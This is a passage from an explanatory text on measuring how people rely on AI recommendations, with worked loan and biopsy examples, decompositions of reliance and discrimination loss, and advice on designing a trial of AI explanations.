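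In the example with 200 loans, suppose the only useful clue in the file is the age of the applicant's proof of income. The 80 disagreements in which one side was right divide as follows.

| Income document | Model right | Officer right | Whom the ideal user follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a year old (40 cases) | 33 | 7 | The model |
| More than a year old (40 cases) | 12 | 28 | The officer |

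The ideal user is right in 105 + 33 + 28 = 166 cases, or 83%. No one can reach 92.5% because the file doesn't show every mistake. Since the model alone is right in 75% of cases, the most anyone could gain is 8 percentage points. Officers without an explanation gained 1.5 points, and officers with one gained 2.5.

Guo, Wu and colleagues divide the gap between real people and the ideal user into two parts. Reliance loss comes from accepting too much or too little advice overall, and discrimination loss comes from accepting it in the wrong cases. They separate the two by imagining a second ideal user who must accept advice in as many disagreements as the real people did, but can choose which ones.

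| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which officers took the advice | 41 of 80 | 57 of 80 |
| Accuracy of the ideal user | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy of an ideal user who accepts as often as the officers | 82.8% | 79.6% |
| Accuracy of the officers | 76.5% | 77.5% |
| Reliance loss | 0.2 points | 3.4 points |
| Discrimination loss | 6.3 points | 2.1 points |

Without an explanation, the officers accepted about the right amount of advice but often in the wrong cases. With one, they accepted too much.

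In the disagreements, officers took right advice 60% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time without the explanation, and 80% and 60% with it. The gap is 20 points in both conditions, so the last row doesn't show that the explanation made officers much better at telling right advice from wrong. Discrimination loss also depends on how often people accept advice. A person who accepts everything has no discrimination loss, because there is only one way to accept everything. A team that uses this method should also report the gap.

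Guo, Wu and colleagues applied the method to the law school admission questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, described earlier. Nearly all of people's loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, and little came from accepting somewhat too much of it. If this is correct, general warnings to trust the model less would hardly have helped, and people needed to know which recommendations were likely to be wrong.

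The size of that loss is uncertain because, in the main analysis, the ideal user learned from the same answers that determined the score, and so in effect knew in advance which questions the model would get wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues report that a more cautious calculation, which groups similar cases and tests the result on other cases, supports their conclusions.

They also reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews and found that even the ideal user was only marginally more accurate than the model alone, so no explanation could have produced much complementary performance. A team can check for this in a small pilot by recording people's answers without advice and comparing them with the model's.

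### Lost information and misused information

People can fall short of the ideal user because a fact never influenced their decisions, or because it did and they drew the wrong conclusion from it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, provide a way to tell these apart. Their idea is to hand people's decisions to an ideal user who can't see the case but knows how those decisions relate to the truth. If R is the score of an ideal user who sees the whole case, D the score of one who sees only people's decisions, and B the score people actually achieved, then

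R − B = (R − D) + (D − B).

The first difference, R − D, measures lost information, which people's decisions don't reflect. The second, D − B, measures misused information, which their decisions reflect but they acted on badly.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman give the example of a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, an unnecessary one scores 0, and not ordering one scores 0.5. In an invented group of 100 patients, the physician strongly suspects disease in 20, of whom 16 are ill, and moderately suspects it in another 20, of whom 6 are ill. The physician orders a biopsy for all 40 and scores 22 + 60 × 0.5 = 52, or 0.52 per patient.

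An ideal user who saw only the physician's levels of suspicion would order biopsies only for the first 20 patients, because fewer than half of the others are ill. This choice scores 16 + 80 × 0.5 = 56, or 0.56 per patient. If an ideal user with the full record could score 0.62, the physician has misused information worth 0.04 and lost information worth 0.06.

The two losses need different remedies. Feedback on how often a medium suspicion turns out to be right could prevent the unnecessary biopsies, even if the physician gets no explanation. To recover the lost information, the physician needs help finding something in the record, and an explanation might provide that help.

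*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* describes how an analyst can use ordinary machine-learning tools to find information that people underuse. The analyst trains one model to predict the right answer from people's decisions alone, and a second to predict it from those decisions plus the information in question, such as the date of a document. If the second model's predictions lead to better decisions, people haven't made full use of that information.

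The same paper uses this idea to adapt SHAP, an explanation method based on the Shapley values described earlier, so that it highlights the items that contribute something people's own decisions lack. In an online experiment, participants who saw the new explanation alongside the ordinary one improved more over unaided decisions than those who saw only the ordinary one. This is encouraging because the designers based the explanation on what people were missing, which most explanation methods ignore.

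*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that a model's score on a standard test measures the value of its advice alone, whereas a person making a decision cares about the value of the advice and their own information together. A very accurate model that repeats what officers already know could help them less than a weaker one that provides information they lack.

### How an explanation can help without adding information

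The comparison with an ideal user leads to a puzzle. As explained earlier, an explanation computed only from the model and the case adds no information for someone who already has the case and the recommendation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that it therefore can't improve an ideal user's decisions:

R(case, recommendation, explanation) = R(case, recommendation),

where R is the ideal user's expected score with the information in brackets. By the same reasoning, even the recommendation is worthless to an ideal user who can see everything the model saw.

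The meta-analyses described earlier found that real people do benefit from recommendations, so the proof mainly shows how much they differ from the ideal user, who reads every page at once, forgets nothing and knows exactly how each fact relates to the outcome. A route drawn through a maze contains only what is already in the maze, but it saves a person from having to trace every passage. Similarly, an explanation of the visible case can save effort and prevent oversights, but an experiment with easy cases and unlimited time could miss this benefit.

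The proof also doesn't apply to an explanation that contains information from outside the case. If the screen quotes a guideline the physician has never read, even an ideal user could learn from it. An ideal user would learn nothing from a model's record of past mistakes, because the proof assumes they already know it, but most real users don't.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman use their framework to dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only by allowing verification. They argue that information can be useful without revealing the right answer, for instance by showing people that the model is unreliable and that they should rely more on their own knowledge. A note that a model often misjudges applicants with new jobs doesn't verify anything about the current applicant, but it could lead an officer to ask for an employment contract. This is a good objection to the strict version of Fok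 and Weld's thesis, though it doesn't establish how large such benefits are.

Their reanalysis of the hotel reviews shows how easily a gain in accuracy can mislead.

| Explanation shown with the prediction | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map of influential words | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Heat map of random words | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

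Highlighting random words can't help anyone recognise a fake review, but it raised people's accuracy almost as much as the real explanation did. This was probably because people followed the model more often, and the model was far more accurate than they were.

For the beer and book reviews in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, Guo, Ustun and Hullman calculate that the explanations contained little that people's own answers didn't already reflect, and they say their framework would have predicted the lack of improvement. This is a reason to try the method before a trial, but it doesn't prove that the method can forecast the result, because they already knew the experiment's results when they made the calculation.

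### What researchers measure now

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* is the most recent review of how researchers measure reliance. Its search, which ended in December 2025, produced 729 results. Only 22 studies met the review's criteria, which included using an objective measure of appropriate reliance. Sixteen of the 22 reported accuracy, 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance. About ten used the two ratios of correct switching and correct persistence.

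All eight studies that reported underreliance also reported overreliance, but five others reported overreliance without underreliance. A design that led people to reject every recommendation would score perfectly on overreliance. At least one of the five, by Buçinca and colleagues, also reported accuracy, which limits the problem but doesn't show how much correct advice people rejected.

Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and seven simulated the model instead of building one. The studies averaged about 309 participants, but members of the public who judge loan applications for a small payment may behave quite differently from loan officers. About half of the studies acknowledged this limitation.

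The review counts seven positive effects on appropriate reliance, five negative ones and six cases with no explicit effect. These counts cover everything the studies investigated, including second opinions, cognitive forcing and task difficulty. Explanations based on similar examples or on feature weights are among the methods with no explicit effect. The counts don't account for effect size or study quality, so they show that results are mixed but not how well any method works.

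The usual measures also assume that each recommendation is either right or wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. If the output is factual, a team can divide it into claims and treat each as a case, much as Worledge and colleagues did with the requirements for a default judgment. There may be no right answer to count when the output is a matter of opinion.

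### Designing a trial

A lender that wants to test an explanation could randomly assign its officers to four groups.

| What officers see | Why the trial needs this group |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | To separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice |
| Recommendation and confidence score | To find out whether the explanation is better than something simpler |
| Recommendation and explanation | To test the explanation itself |
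| Recommendation and an explanation with random content | To find out whether people use the content or only respond to the presence of reasons |

The result with random heat maps makes the last group worth including. Since including it means deliberately misleading officers, the lender should do so only with old cases, where the decisions have no consequences.

Officers should answer each case before they see the advice, because the lender can't calculate the two ratios otherwise. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used this procedure. But deciding first can reduce overreliance, so if officers will see the advice immediately in daily work, the trial also needs some officers who see it immediately. The lender can still calculate accuracy, overreliance and underreliance for those officers.

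The test cases should be ones on which the model and the officers are about equally accurate. Otherwise, a screen that simply makes people agree with the model more often will appear to help or harm. The lender can choose such cases even if its model is better overall, but accuracy in the trial will then differ from accuracy in daily work. To correct for this, the lender can put the measured rates of overreliance and underreliance into the formula above, with the model's usual accuracy as a. The result is approximate because people who see more mistakes than usual tend to become warier.

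The trial also needs many cases in which the advice is wrong. In the example with 200 loans, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5%. The lender would need about 28,000 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The fall in correct persistence from 0.60 to 0.40 is much easier to detect. It requires about 94 relevant cases in each group, or roughly 540 decisions, since 35 of the 200 loans are relevant. If the advice were wrong half the time, about 270 decisions in each group would be enough. The true numbers are higher because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of decisions from different people.

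The trial should mainly test whether the explanation changes acceptance of right and wrong advice by different amounts, which statisticians call an interaction. In the example, among cases where officers disagreed with the advice at first, the explanation raised acceptance by 20 points for both right and wrong advice. The interaction is therefore zero, as it would be if the explanation only made the advice more persuasive. Over all 200 cases, acceptance rose by 6 points for right advice and 14 points for wrong advice. These figures make the explanation look worse than it is, because officers already agreed with most of the right advice and had less room to change. The lender should decide before the trial whether to calculate the interaction over all cases or only the disagreements.

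It can be hard to know which decisions were right. A lender sees whether a borrower repays only if it approved the loan, and a physician who doesn't order a biopsy may never learn whether the patient was ill. Old cases with known outcomes therefore leave out many of the applicants the lender refused, and the model may be wrong most often about these applicants. The lender can partly fill this gap by planting errors that can be recognized without knowing the outcome. For example, it could replace the current income in some files with an outdated one and see whether loan officers notice.

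Finally, the lender should run the study with the officers who will use the screen, give them a realistic number of files, and record how long each decision takes. If the explanation in the example added 30 seconds to each of the 200 cases, officers would spend an extra 100 minutes to make two more right decisions, or 50 minutes for each. An explanation that leaves accuracy unchanged but saves 30 seconds per case could be more useful, as long as overreliance doesn't rise.
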